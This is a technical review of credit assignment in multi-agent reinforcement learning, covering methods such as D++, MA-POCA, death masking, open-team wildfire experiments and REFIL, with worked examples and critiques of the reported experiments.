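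With 18 rovers of three types and ten points of interest, rovers that used exact copies or learned from the team reward failed to learn to coordinate. Choosing the imagined partners' types at random worked reasonably well, and learning which types to choose gave a team reward more than 40% higher than random choice. In tests with 27 rovers, the learned choice kept its advantage with up to 15 types, while the score with exact copies fell almost to zero beyond nine types. When all the rovers were the same type, every way of choosing partners worked equally well, as expected.

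These later results are hard to reconcile with the success that Rahmattalabi and colleagues report for D++ in mixed teams. The formula predicts the later results for exact copies, because when a point needs one robot of each type, adding more robots of a type already present cannot complete the group. Rahmattalabi and colleagues may have included other types among the imagined partners, or some other difference between the experiments may explain the conflicting results.

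Dixit and colleagues' method for learning which partners to imagine assumes that each rover knows which types are available. When the rovers started with a strong but incorrect belief about which types were useful, they did not learn to correct it.

Another variation, from Tumer, Bejarano and colleagues' *Counterfactuals in a Multiagent Domain*, distributes the copies among the points within a certain distance of the agent instead of putting them all at one point. They report "some improvement" over standard D++ with 20 agents and a requirement of five observers per point, and describe their results as initial.

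### Rewarding exploration without a model of the reward

Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, compare a rover's current observation with its observation one step earlier. They keep the teammates' observations unchanged and do not add imagined partners. This comparison measures how the rover's latest move affected the team's exploration, so the program does not need to calculate rewards for scenes that never happened.

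The starting formula for rover i is

$$\hat r_i=\log p(o_i\mid o_{-i})-\log p(\tilde o_i\mid o_{-i})$$

where oᵢ is its current observation, õᵢ its previous one and o₋ᵢ the current observations of its teammates. To estimate these probabilities, a fixed random network compresses each observation to four numbers, and the program joins the numbers for all the rovers into one description of the team. It uses stored descriptions to set a search radius, then counts how many of rover i's past observations lie within that radius of the current observation and of the previous one. A larger count stands for a more likely observation.

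The paper's explanation of which observations to reward contradicts its algorithm. According to the explanation, a rover gets more if its current observation fits the team's past behaviour better than its previous one did. But the algorithm reverses the sign of its estimate of this difference before making it positive and capping it at 5. If nine past observations are near the current one and four are near the previous one, the estimate is 0.75 and the reward is 0.39. With the counts swapped, the reward is 1.13. The algorithm therefore gives less familiar observations a larger reward, which suits exploration.

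The researchers compared their new reward with a baseline that rewarded each rover for observations unlike its own earlier ones, averaging results over ten runs. The new reward did better in all three tests with two points of interest, which used teams of 6, 8 and 10 rovers and required 3, 4 and 5 observers respectively. In tests with a single point, teams of 3, 4, 5 and 6 rovers succeeded only if every rover took part. The baseline failed there, but rovers trained with the new reward learned to coordinate. Adding the baseline's reward to the new one often sped up learning, but helped less when there was only one point.

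These experiments don't isolate the effect of team size, because the number of observers needed always rose with the number of rovers. They also don't include D++, so they don't show which method is better. Part of the improvement may come from another feature of the design, which multiplies the exploration reward by a point's value when a rover comes within range of that point. A lone rover can therefore gain from reaching a point before its partners, as it does under D++. If the baseline had no such multiplier, the comparison is biased towards the new method.

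Aydeniz and colleagues expect their estimates to become less accurate as teams grow. The description of the team has four numbers per rover, or 40 for ten rovers. If one rover dropped out, it would have only 36, and the program could not directly compare it with the descriptions stored earlier in the episode. The designer would have to fill the gap with placeholder values or start a new record. D++ avoids this problem because its formula needs only the reward for whichever rovers are present.

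## Agents that die or appear during an episode

An agent may leave its team before the reward for its most useful action arrives. Cohen and colleagues at Unity call this the posthumous credit assignment problem. They also developed MA-POCA, a version of COMA that processes only the agents present at each step, without placeholders for the rest.

The test game Dungeon Escape shows the problem. Five agents share a room with a green dragon that holds a key and two pink dragons that try to eat the nearest agent. An agent can kill the green dragon only by running into it, which removes both from the game. The key then drops, and if another agent carries it to the door, the whole team receives a reward of 1. If the green dragon reaches a portal first, the episode ends without that reward.

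Suppose the survivors reach the door ten steps after the sacrifice, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.99. At the moment of the sacrifice, the reward is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, to the team. But the dead agent's record of observations, actions and rewards ends ten steps before the reward arrives, so its total reward is 0. An algorithm that trains each agent only on its own record therefore gives the sacrifice no credit.

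Such an algorithm can teach agents to avoid the sacrifice. An agent that hangs back while a teammate attacks is still present when the team escapes, so its record includes the reward. If a teammate attacks in half of the episodes in which an agent hangs back, that agent receives about 0.45 on average, compared with 0 for attacking. Each agent then learns to leave the attack to the others, although they all share one reward.

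### Absorbing states

The usual remedy is to keep the dead agent's record open. The agent enters an absorbing state, in which it receives the same placeholder observation at every step until the whole team's episode ends. If *o*ᵢᵃᵇˢ is the placeholder for agent i, then

$$p(o_i^{abs}\mid o_i^{abs},u_i)=1\ \text{ for every action } u_i,\qquad P(s'\mid s,\mathbf{u})=P(s'\mid s,\mathbf{u}_{-i})$$

The left-hand equation means that no action gets the agent out of this state. The right-hand one means that the agent's actions no longer affect what happens to the team.

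Formally, this solves the problem because the number of agents stays constant, so the standard mathematical model of cooperating agents applies unchanged. The dead agent's record now includes the reward at the door, and the value of that reward can pass back through ten placeholder steps to the attack. An agent that has not yet appeared can be in the same kind of state.

Placeholders require a critic large enough for the biggest possible team, and the program has to process and store them like any other observation. Cohen and colleagues point out that once more than half the team has gone, the program uses more memory and communication for absent agents than for present ones. If many machines run the simulation and send their records to a central one for training, the placeholders also take up bandwidth. Designers can avoid some of this overhead by adding the placeholders only at the critic's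 input, but this makes the algorithm more complicated and less general.

Placeholders also make learning harder, because the same placeholder can precede a win or a loss. The critic must then fit very different returns to the same observation. A separate placeholder for each outcome would help, but the outcome may be unknown when the agent dies. This affects a central critic less, because it also receives the survivors' observations, which help it distinguish a winning position from a losing one.

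Designers still use absorbing states. In the game world described in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), players die if they lose all their health or run into lava, and the episode continues until everyone is dead. The program hides dead players from the others, replaces their actions with "do nothing" and adds a flag to their observations to show that they are dead. The paper raises the concern that better players could pull further ahead because they live longer and gather more useful experience, but this did not happen in 100 million steps of training.

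### Learning to average with empty places

To measure how much placeholder inputs impair learning, Cohen and colleagues trained small networks to average up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, with the count varying between examples. A fully connected network always received ten inputs in shuffled order, with a fixed placeholder value in the empty places. A network with self-attention, which can process a list of any length, received only the numbers to be averaged.

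Each test used 20 random seeds. The fully connected network needed more examples as the maximum number of empty slots increased. The attention network learned faster, and its performance depended less on how much that number varied.

Placeholders of −1, 0 and 1 worked about equally well, and the fully connected network eventually learned the task with each of them. It could not learn the task with a placeholder of 0.4, which lies inside the range of the real data. A random number is almost never exactly 0.4, so the placeholders could in principle be distinguished from real data. But a network that gives similar outputs for similar inputs cannot treat 0.4 as an empty place and 0.4001 as a number to include. In a team of agents, a placeholder that resembles a real observation would cause the same problem.

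The task was much easier when every example had the same number of empty places. If there are always four zeros among the ten inputs, the network only has to add up the inputs and divide by six. If the number of zeros varies, it also has to count them and change the divisor, which is harder for a small network. This suggests that most of the difficulty comes from variation in the number of absent agents.

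The comparison favours attention, however, because the attention block ends by averaging over all the items present, which is almost the computation the task requires. The test is good evidence that placeholders slow down a fully connected network, but weaker evidence that attention would have as large an advantage in predicting a team's return, which is rarely a simple average.

### Death masking

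*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways of handling dead agents in StarCraft battles, where some units usually die before the fight is over. Its algorithm, MAPPO, extends PPO, a standard single-agent method that limits how far a policy can change in one update. MAPPO gives the critic global information about the game but has no counterfactual baseline.

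| Treatment | Critic's input for a dead agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Death masking | Zeros plus the agent's ID number | Strong overall |
| No masking | The usual global state, with the agent's own features at zero | Much worse than death masking |
| Ending the record at death | None, with later team rewards added to the agent's last reward | Much worse than death masking |
| Masking without an ID | Zeros only | Worse on a map where agents have different roles |

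The researchers explain that agents are dead in only about 20% of the time steps on most maps. Without masking, the critic's input in those steps mixes zeros with live information, and it has too few examples to learn what each mixture means. With masking, it has to learn only one number for each dead agent, the average reward that follows that agent's death. The critic's errors were indeed smaller with masking on the vast majority of maps.

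Posthumous credit does not strictly require placeholders, because the program can end the dead agent's record and credit the team's later rewards to its last step. In the Dungeon Escape example, the program would replace the sacrificing agent's last reward of 0 with 0.90, the discounted value of what the team earned later. Yu and colleagues call this theoretically correct, but it makes the credit noisier. Everything that happens to the team after the death affects the estimate, and the critic's predictions can no longer reduce the effect of chance.

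Death masking weakens the credit for a useful death. MAPPO estimates an action's advantage by averaging many forecasts. Each forecast uses the actual rewards for some number of steps and the critic's prediction after that. A masked critic without memory predicts the same value for a dead agent whether the team is about to win or lose. Only forecasts that include the final reward therefore differ between a sacrifice that worked and a pointless death.

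Cohen and colleagues use an averaging parameter of 0.95, which gives these long forecasts about 60% of the weight if the reward arrives ten steps later. The two deaths then differ in credit by 0.54 (0.60 × 0.90), whereas an accurate critic would give a difference of 0.90. If the reward arrives thirty steps later, the difference is 0.16, compared with 0.74 for an accurate critic. Death masking therefore seems better suited to battles that end soon after a unit dies than to tasks in which a sacrifice is rewarded much later.

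### How MA-POCA works

MA-POCA keeps COMA's idea of comparing an agent's action with its alternatives, but removes absent agents from the calculation. At each step, it works as follows:

1. **Encode the active agents.** A network turns each active agent's observation into a list of numbers, called a code. Agents with the same kind of observation share one encoder. Dead agents and those yet to appear have no code.
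2. **Combine the codes.** Self-attention adds to each agent's code a weighted mixture of all the codes, with weights that depend on how relevant each one is. The program then averages the results into a summary of fixed length. The order of the agents makes no difference.
3. **Train the group value.** A critic predicts the team's return from this summary. Its training target combines the rewards that follow with its own prediction for whichever agents are active later.
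4. **Train a baseline for each agent.** A separate network predicts the team's return from the other agents' observations and actions, together with the observation, but not the action, of the agent whose credit the program is calculating.
5. **Subtract.** The agent's advantage is the target from step 3 minus the baseline from step 4.

The target in step 3 is what carries credit past a death. Looking n steps ahead, it is

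$$\text{target}_n = r_{t+1}+\gamma\,r_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}\,r_{t+n}+\gamma^{n}\,V(\text{agents active at } t+n)$$

and the algorithm uses a weighted average of these targets over different values of n. The agents active at time t + n need not be those active at time t. An agent that dies in between still gets credit based on what the survivors can achieve. If a new agent appears, the target for earlier actions includes what the enlarged team can achieve.

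Suppose one agent stands beside the green dragon and attacks half the time. If it attacks, the team escapes ten steps later; otherwise, the team fails. The target is 0.90 for attacking and 0 for waiting, and an accurate baseline is 0.45, so the advantage is 0.45 for attacking and −0.45 for waiting. The target of 0.90 already reflects the loss of a teammate, because it is what the team can earn with only four survivors.

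COMA sums the critic's values for every possible action to get its baseline, so it needs a finite list of actions. MA-POCA learns the baseline directly from data, so it also works for continuous actions such as setting a steering angle. The researchers kept the baseline and the group value in separate networks because each step provides one training example for the group value but one for every active agent's baseline. They suspected that the baseline would dominate a shared network, and separate networks performed better.

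Because step 2 takes an average, it can lose information about the size of the team. If all the active agents have identical observations, the attention mixture and the average are the same for two agents as for three. In the earlier task B, one worker earns 0 and two earn 12, but MA-POCA's group value must be the same in both cases if the workers' observations are identical and don't include the team's size. Agents in different places usually have different observations, so this is less of a problem in the games that Cohen and colleagues used. It could matter for identical agents in a task where an agent's observations don't show how many others are present.

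### What the experiments found

Cohen and colleagues tested MA-POCA in four environments, two with a fixed team and two in which the team changes:

- In **Push Block**, three agents push five blocks into a goal area. Small blocks earn 1, medium ones 2 and large ones 3, and the larger blocks need two or three agents to move them.
- In **Simple Spread**, three agents try to cover three landmarks without colliding.
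- In **Baton Pass**, an agent collects an orb for a team reward of 1 and then presses a button, which creates a new orb and a new agent. Only the newest agent can collect the next orb. The game ends after 20 orbs.
- In **Dungeon Escape**, the team needs one agent to sacrifice itself for the key.

Baton Pass also gives agents a reason to leave. They are large enough to block one another, and the team receives a small penalty at every step for each agent present. An agent that has finished its work can help by leaving through an exit zone, but it earns no direct reward for doing so. An algorithm that trains each agent on its own record would teach it to stay, because that record includes the reward for every orb the others collect while it is present. This reward easily outweighs the penalty if the others collect orbs at a reasonable pace.

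The researchers compared MA-POCA with COMA, which filled in zeros for absent agents, and with PPO, which trained each agent on its own observations and experience, running each algorithm with ten random seeds. MA-POCA learned slightly faster than COMA in the two environments with fixed teams, and much faster in Baton Pass and Dungeon Escape, where its results also varied less between runs. COMA eventually reached the optimal policy in those two environments as well, so absorbing states did not prevent it from learning about posthumous rewards, but they seem to have made learning slower and less reliable.

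PPO settled on inferior policies in all four environments. Its failures in Push Block and Simple Spread can't be due to posthumous credit, since no agent leaves in either. The researchers attribute them to each agent's limited view of what the others are doing. The evidence for a posthumous credit problem is more specific in Dungeon Escape, where the PPO agents learned to use the key when they found it, but the team escaped only about half the time, when an agent happened to bump into the green dragon. Their average reward also fell during training, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the dragon, as we would expect from agents that learn only from their own records.

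It is less clear how much of MA-POCA's gain comes from removing the placeholders, because the researchers also replaced the fully connected network with attention, which may help for other reasons. A fully connected critic has to learn that swapping two identical agents makes no difference, whereas attention has this property from the start. MA-POCA also had a small lead with fixed teams, where there were no placeholders to remove, which suggests that some of the gain is unrelated to absent agents. Testing a version of COMA with attention over both active agents and placeholders would have separated the two effects.

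Four environments are also a small sample, and the researchers designed the two with changing teams themselves because they found no suitable existing ones. They reimplemented COMA so that it learned its baseline directly, as MA-POCA does. The original COMA paper suggested this design but used a different critic in its main experiments, so the comparison does not show how COMA would have performed with that critic.

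### Departures that no agent chose

Researchers still use and adapt MA-POCA. *Abstracting Geo-specific Terrains to Scale Up Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, cites 2024 experiments by Koresh and colleagues in which the agents had different capabilities. But how much posthumous credit matters depends on the task, especially on whether agents can choose to leave.

de Souza Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, trained teams of drones to collect data from sensors on the ground. Some drones failed permanently at random during a mission. As in MA-POCA, the critic used attention over the active agents only, and so did the policy. It also attached a learned label to each agent's data, which can help a network to tell identical agents apart.

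Unlike MA-POCA, the drone algorithm stops a failed drone's training target at its last reward, while the survivors' targets continue. All the drones share one critic value, so the critic fits the average of these targets. If one of five drones fails, only four of the five targets include future rewards, so the critic learns to count those rewards at four-fifths of their value for that step. If failures are rare and random, the effect over many episodes is roughly the same as slightly lowering the discount factor.

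This simpler rule appears to have done little harm. The drones remained effective after losses, and the researchers found no evidence that posthumous credit was a practical issue. This is probably because the team receives 10 points as soon as a drone collects a sensor's data, so most of the reward for a drone's work arrives while it is still flying. A drone also cannot help the team by crashing. Training with failures did not consistently improve on training without them, perhaps because the drones had already learned to work in teams of different sizes.

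Llanes, Jensen and Coogan (2026) combined several of these techniques in *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies*. In a pursuit game, they trained two evaders to make two pursuers collide, using MAPPO with death masking and a flag that shows whether each agent is active. They also cut off the critic's forecast for inactive agents. If the cut-off applies from the step at which an evader drops out, that evader gets no credit for what its partner achieves afterwards. This would be a poor choice for Dungeon Escape, where an agent's sacrifice is valuable only because of what its teammates do next.

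Random departures also add noise to the credit of the agents that remain. Suppose a breakdown lowers a team's expected return from 0.90 to 0.70. Under MA-POCA, the target for every agent active just before the breakdown drops by about 0.20, whatever that agent was doing. If breakdowns are independent of the agents' actions, these drops and the corresponding gains in episodes without a breakdown cancel out on average, so they do not bias the agents' policy updates.

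Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Turnover-Orthogonal Credit Assignment for Open-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to separate the effects of agents arriving, leaving or being replaced from credit for actions, so that surviving agents don't gain or lose credit for changes outside their control. Their method, TOCA, gives the critic information about these changes and the current set of agents, then calculates a counterfactual credit for each agent.

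The separation has to distinguish accidents from departures that agents cause. If it removed the effect of every departure, it would also remove the credit for killing the green dragon. Some cases lie in between, as when a robot doubles its risk of breaking down by taking a shortcut over rough ground.

In controlled tests, TOCA earned higher returns than MAPPO-style critics that also received information about turnover. Thakur and Singhal tested a variant with a softer weighting of the credit for interactions between agents, using a version of the landmark-covering task where agents are replaced during the episode. This variant had the best average return when turnover was high. The result is evidence for separating turnover from credit for actions when replacements arrive. Because every agent that leaves is replaced, the task does not test how a team should credit a member whose place stays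 empty.

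## Firefighting agents that drop out and return

When a firefighting robot runs out of suppressant, it stops working for a while and then comes back. Saleh Abadi and Soh used simulated firefighters of this kind to measure how openness affects credit assignment. They conclude that openness makes agents get the wrong credit, and cite lower rewards and unstable training as evidence. Rewards fell, but the open versions of the task were also harder, so the experiment cannot show that wrong credit caused the drop.

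### The wildfire task

*Wildfire* is part of free-range-zoo, a library of simulated environments in which agents and tasks can appear and disappear. Fires on a grid grow and spread to neighbouring cells, and agents fight them with a limited supply of suppressant. In *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025* (Patino, Redder and colleagues, 2025), the team gains 2ᵏ for putting out a fire that needs k agents and loses 1 for every fire that burns out.

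Saleh Abadi and Soh used a 3-by-3 grid with three agents and two medium fires. The agents cannot move. At each step, an agent either fights a fire or does nothing, and the episode ends when no fires are left. There were five conditions:

| Condition | What changes during an episode |
|---|---|
| No openness | The agents, tasks and equipment stay fixed |
| Agent openness | Agents stop fighting to refill their tanks or repair equipment |
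| Task openness | Fires grow or shrink, and new ones start |
| Type openness | Equipment wears out or recovers, which changes an agent's range, capacity and power |
| All openness | All of the above |

The researchers trained two algorithms in each condition. One was DQN (deep Q-network), which learns the value of each action by moving its prediction towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{u'}Q(s',u')$$

that is, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. They chose DQN to represent temporal credit assignment, which links actions to later rewards. MAPPO, with its central critic, represented structural credit assignment, which divides credit among agents. Both algorithms need inputs of a fixed size, so the researchers padded the observations with placeholder values and masked any actions that were unavailable. They call this a workaround, and expect both algorithms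 to do much worse if the number of agents or tasks has no upper limit.

An agent that is refilling stays in the episode but can only do nothing. Its record continues, so it includes the reward if teammates put out a fire that the agent had weakened. Unlike the sacrificed agent in Dungeon Escape, it cannot miss a later team reward, which removes the most obvious way for an absence to distort an agent's credit.

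### Permanent turnover and temporary absence

Before the experiment, Saleh Abadi and Soh analysed how permanent turnover and temporary absence affect the assumptions behind credit assignment.

| Assumption | Turnover | Absence |
|---|---|---|
| The set of agents is fixed | Breaks it | Complicates it |
| The set of tasks is fixed | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| The reward function stays the same | Breaks it | Complicates it |
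| The next state and reward depend only on the current state and action (the Markov property) | No significant effect | Complicates it |
| The same action in the same state has similar outcomes | Breaks it | Complicates it |

They argue that turnover removes a contributor partway through a task, so the algorithm has to divide later rewards among a different team, while an absence only leaves a gap in the agent's history.

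Some of these entries depend on how the designer describes the task. The wildfire reward function does not change when an agent leaves, since a fire that needs two agents is worth 4 whoever is present, but the team's chance of earning that reward does. Similarly, an absence is compatible with the Markov property if the state includes whatever determines when the agent can work again. According to free-range-zoo's *Source code for free_range_zoo.envs.wildfire.env.wildfire*, the simulator's state includes every agent's suppressant and equipment. By default, though, agents cannot see how much suppressant their teammates have, so an agent may attack a large fire expecting help from a teammate that has run out. This problem comes from missing information and would remain even if every agent received perfectly accurate credit.

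Every agent that stops fighting fires in the wildfire task can return, so the agent-openness condition tests absence but not turnover, which is only half of this analysis. According to the researchers' table, absence is the milder disruption for three of the four assumptions that either one affects.

### What happened when the task opened up

Saleh Abadi and Soh trained the algorithms for 160,000 episodes and evaluated the learned policies in 250 runs with one fixed random seed. They report the rewards and losses only in charts, without exact values.

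Both algorithms earned the highest rewards with no openness. Rewards fell significantly under agent openness, fell further under task openness, and were lowest when agents, tasks and types all changed. Type openness alone reduced rewards less. The losses, which measure the networks' training errors, declined smoothly in the closed task but were noisier and fell more slowly in the open ones, where training took around 1.2 times as long to converge.

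The researchers interpret the noisy losses as a sign that the networks could no longer identify which actions or agents had earned the reward. They also say coordination collapsed when everything changed at once, leaving fires to burn out. But they report no direct measurement of coordination or of how accurately any agent was credited.

Task openness seems to have lowered rewards more than agent openness did, yet MAPPO's losses were slightly more stable under task openness. If both measures tracked misassigned credit, we would expect them to rank the two conditions the same way.

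The researchers also do not report repeated training runs. Evaluating a policy 250 times gives a good estimate of how well that policy performs, but another training run in the same condition might produce a better or worse policy, so small differences between conditions may be due to chance.

### Misassigned credit or a harder task

Rewards can fall under agent openness just because fewer agents are working. Suppose a fire needs two agents, three can reach it, and each spends a third of its time refilling. If they refill at independent times, at least two are available only about 74% of the time. The team would lose some fires even if every agent had learned exactly what its actions were worth.

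The same issue affects a result that Saleh Abadi and Soh cite from a 2020 mapping experiment by Wakilpoor and colleagues. Removing one agent increased the time to finish by about 50%, and removing two nearly tripled it. Saleh Abadi and Soh take this to mean that learned coordination fails when the team changes. But if the original team had three members, the loss of labour alone would account for the whole slowdown, because a job shared equally by three workers takes two of them 1.5 times as long and one of them three times as long.

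Random breakdowns can also make losses noisier simply by making returns harder to predict. If one agent always puts out a fire worth 4, a critic can learn to predict 4 with no error. If random breakdowns then cause half the fires to burn out, the return is either 4 or −1. The best prediction is 1.5, which is wrong by 2.5 every time, so the mean squared error cannot fall below 6.25. This example has only one agent, so the extra error does not come from dividing credit.

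Another possible cause is non-stationarity, meaning that the consequences of an agent's actions change during training. As teammates learn, their behaviour changes, and values learned from older experience become outdated. Saleh Abadi and Soh cite evidence that DQN's rewards fell almost to zero in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, when the pole's mass changed. CartPole has only one agent, so this failure occurred without teammates to share the credit.

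The choice of algorithms makes these causes harder to separate. Neither DQN nor MAPPO calculates what the team would have earned if one agent had acted differently or been absent. The researchers also changed the task between conditions but never varied the credit rule alone, so they cannot tell how much of the fall in reward a better rule would prevent.

### Results from the MOASEI competition

The same wildfire task was part of MOASEI, a competition for methods that handle open agent systems. Eleven teams registered for the first edition in 2025 and four submitted entries. MOASEI's *About the Competition* describes three versions of the wildfire task:

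- WS1 starts with all agents present and two medium fires, and new fires appear slowly.
- WS2 is the same except that new fires appear quickly.
- WS3 starts with no agents present and four medium fires, and new fires appear quickly.

The organisers compared the entries with simple rules that involve no learning, such as always fighting the smallest fire. The table shows the average reward per episode over 256 runs. The organisers say the evaluation configurations were held out from training, so details may differ from the public descriptions.

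| Policy | WS1 | WS2 | WS3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always idle | −2.54 | −4.20 | −6.00 |
| Fight the largest fire | 4.52 | 3.26 | −2.80 |
| Fight the smallest fire | 5.23 | 6.46 | −0.34 |
| Markov Mayhem (graph neural network) | 5.18 | 6.48 | −0.30 |
| University of Tehran (convolutional network) | 5.27 | 6.53 | −0.39 |

The smallest-fire rule earned 5.57 less in WS3 than in WS1. This drop can only come from the task, because the rule has no critic and receives no credit. The two neural-network entries lost almost the same amount, 5.48 and 5.66. They did not fall behind the rule in WS3, as we might have expected them to if openness had seriously damaged what they learned. The organisers found no statistically significant difference between either entry and the rule. This is only weak evidence that the entries' credit was accurate, because the organisers do not explain how the entrants assigned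 it, and a better policy than the rule may exist.

Reward can rise or fall when a task becomes more open. Idle agents lose 1 for each fire that burns out, and their scores imply that the average number of fires rose from about 2.5 in WS1 to 4.2 in WS2. Extra fires also give agents more chances to earn reward. From WS1 to WS2, the reward rose by 1.23 under the smallest-fire rule and fell by 1.26 under the largest-fire rule. Comparing raw rewards between an open and a closed task can therefore be misleading in either direction.

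The wildfire scores do not establish Patino and colleagues' claim that graph neural networks are highly adaptable when agents drop out, since a one-line rule did equally well. WS3 also changes both the team and the number of fires, so it cannot isolate the effect of missing agents. The cybersecurity track came closer to isolating this effect, because only the attackers and defenders came and went. Its only entry, which used weighted scoring, did not differ significantly from the two best simple rules.

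The organisers held a second competition in May 2026. *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* (Patino, Billings and colleagues, 2026) describes a new wildfire track in which the agents' equipment changes over time. Eight teams registered, but only one submitted an entry, a planning method for the ride-sharing track. Passengers appear over time in that track, but the set of drivers is fixed, so the 2026 results add no evidence about teams that change size.

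### An experiment that would separate the causes

The most direct test would be to check the credit itself. After training, a researcher could freeze the agents' policies, save a large number of states, and replay each one with an agent fighting and with the same agent idling. If G is the team's return from that state on, the true advantage of fighting over idling for agent i is

$$\Delta_i(s)=\mathbb{E}[G\mid s,\ i\text{ fights}]-\mathbb{E}[G\mid s,\ i\text{ idles}]$$

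where the averages are over many replays and the teammates follow their frozen policies. The researcher would then compare Δᵢ with the average difference in credit that the algorithm gives to the two actions. If openness causes misassigned credit, the gap should be larger when a teammate is absent or about to leave. The variation between replays would show separately how noisy the credit is.

This is feasible in the wildfire task because free-range-zoo's simulator can start from any state. Testing 1,000 states with three agents, two actions per agent and 100 replays per action would take 600,000 partial episodes, compared with the 160,000 full episodes that Saleh Abadi and Soh used for training.

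Another experiment could measure how much the errors cost the team. It would train one set of agents on the shared team reward and another on difference rewards, with identical networks, fires and refill rules. The researcher would run both sets with a fixed team and with agents that leave to refill, using several training seeds. The numbers below are invented to show how to interpret the results:

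| Credit rule | Fixed team | Agents leave to refill | Fall in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Difference reward | 7.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

In this example, changing only the credit rule prevents half of the fall in reward. The other half may be due to the harder task. If the reward fell by 3 under both rules, there would be no sign that openness made the shared reward a worse guide than it already was.

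Agents refill their tanks by idling, so computing the difference reward by replacing one attack with idling can leave the agent with more suppressant for later. To measure the effect of the agent's presence instead, the researcher would have to keep it idle for the whole episode.

Free-range-zoo also has a built-in alternative to the shared reward, a setting that restricts the reward for a fire to "contributing agents". The code counts only the agents that attack the fire in the step when it goes out. An agent that empties its tank on a fire and leaves just before a teammate puts it out gets nothing. This rule is known to assign credit badly when agents leave, so it would be a useful check on whether the replay test can detect such errors.

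If difference rewards improve the result, they might be correcting credit that went to the wrong agent, or they might just be removing noise, which tends to be greater in a harder task. To distinguish these, the researcher could add a team whose members never leave but have less firefighting power. The library sets power separately from suppressant and fire spread, so the researcher could lower it until the smallest-fire rule earned as much reward as it does when agents leave to refill. If learning agents still did worse in the changing team than in the fixed one, the cause would more likely be the changes in membership than the overall difficulty of the task.

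## Value decomposition trained on StarCraft teams of several sizes

In the wildfire task, padding kept the inputs of DQN and MAPPO at a constant size. *Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal, De Witt and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for padding in QMIX, the value-decomposition method whose mixing network combines the agents' individual values into a team value. Its method, REFIL, trains one model on StarCraft battles with three to eight units on each side. Such a model can calculate a team value for more agents than it was trained with, but the credit it gives them may be wrong.

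### Why QMIX cannot take an extra agent

The 2020 version of *Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* lists three places where QMIX needs a fixed number of units. The network that estimates the value of an agent's actions takes a flat list of numbers, with a segment for each unit. The hypernetworks, which produce the mixing weights, take a similar list describing the full state. They also output a fixed number of weights.

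Suppose the first layer of the mixing network has 32 hidden units. With five agents, that layer needs 5 × 32 = 160 weights, so its hypernetwork has 160 outputs. A sixth agent requires another 32 weights, but the trained hypernetwork has no outputs for them.

Agent IDs are another obstacle to changing the team's size. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer paper on QMIX, describes adding an ID to each agent's observation so that agents sharing a network can still behave differently. If a team trained with five agents gained a sixth, the new agent would have an ID that never appeared in training.

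### From unit features to a team value

The attention version of QMIX describes the state as a table with one row for each unit, friend or enemy, and the same columns in every row. It calculates the team value as follows:

1. **Value each agent's actions.** An attention layer combines the rows of the units that agent i can see, using i's own row to decide how much weight each of them gets. A recurrent network, which carries information over from earlier steps, turns the result into a value Qᵢ for each action. All agents share these networks.
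2. **Generate a row of mixing weights for each agent.** A second attention layer takes the rows of all units, visible or not, and outputs 32 weights per agent. Five agents get five rows of weights, and six agents get six.
3. **Generate the other mixing parameters.** Three more attention layers work in the same way, but the program averages their outputs over the agents, so the number of parameters stays the same for any team.
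4. **Mix the values.** The team value is

$$Q_{tot}=\sigma\!\left(\mathbf{q}^{\top}W_1+\mathbf{b}_1^{\top}\right)\mathbf{w}_2+b_2$$

Here **q** contains the values of the n chosen actions, W₁ consists of the n rows from step 2, and **b**₁, **w**₂ and b₂ come from step 3. The function σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and maps negative ones to the range from −1 to 0. The entries of W₁ and **w**₂ cannot be negative, as in the original QMIX.

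In any one state, this formula can represent agents that complement one another or contribute independently, but not agents that substitute for one another. The slope of σ never falls as its input rises, and the weights are not negative, so raising one agent's value adds at least as much to the team value when a teammate's value is high as when it is low.

On task A from the hand-worked examples, where one worker earns the full 12, this formula's best fit to two agents that act at random is the same as VDN's, with the same errors. Rashid and colleagues cite a result that QMIX's mixing network can approximate any monotonic function. This formula cannot, because the reward on task A never falls when another agent works, and the formula still does not fit it exactly. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) also reports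 limits of VDN and QMIX under redundancy, using a one-step game in which two agents each decide whether to repair a component.

### REFIL's random groups

REFIL adds a second prediction during training. The program picks a probability p at random between 0 and 1, then puts each unit, friend or enemy, in the first group with probability p and otherwise in the second. For every agent it computes two extra values. One, Qᵢⁱⁿ, takes into account only the visible units in the agent's own group, and the other, Qᵢᵒᵘᵗ, only those in the other group. The mixing network combines all 2n values into a second estimate of the team value:

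$$Q_{aux}=\text{mix}\left(Q_1^{in},\dots,Q_n^{in},\,Q_1^{out},\dots,Q_n^{out}\right)$$

The program trains both estimates on the same target, which it computes without any split:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{\mathbf{u}'}Q_{tot}(s',\mathbf{u}'),\qquad L=(1-\lambda)\,(y-Q_{tot})^2+\lambda\,(y-Q_{aux})^2$$

The researchers set λ to 0.5, which gives the two errors equal weight. During play, the agents choose actions using their ordinary values Qᵢ, without the groups.

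Drawing p at random makes every group size equally likely. With eight units on each side, the first group has three or fewer members in 24% of splits. If the program tossed a fair coin for each unit instead, this would happen in only 1% of splits.

The splits might help with new teams because a large battle contains many small situations, such as two units attacking one enemy. A team with an unfamiliar composition can still contain groups whose value the model has often estimated in isolation.

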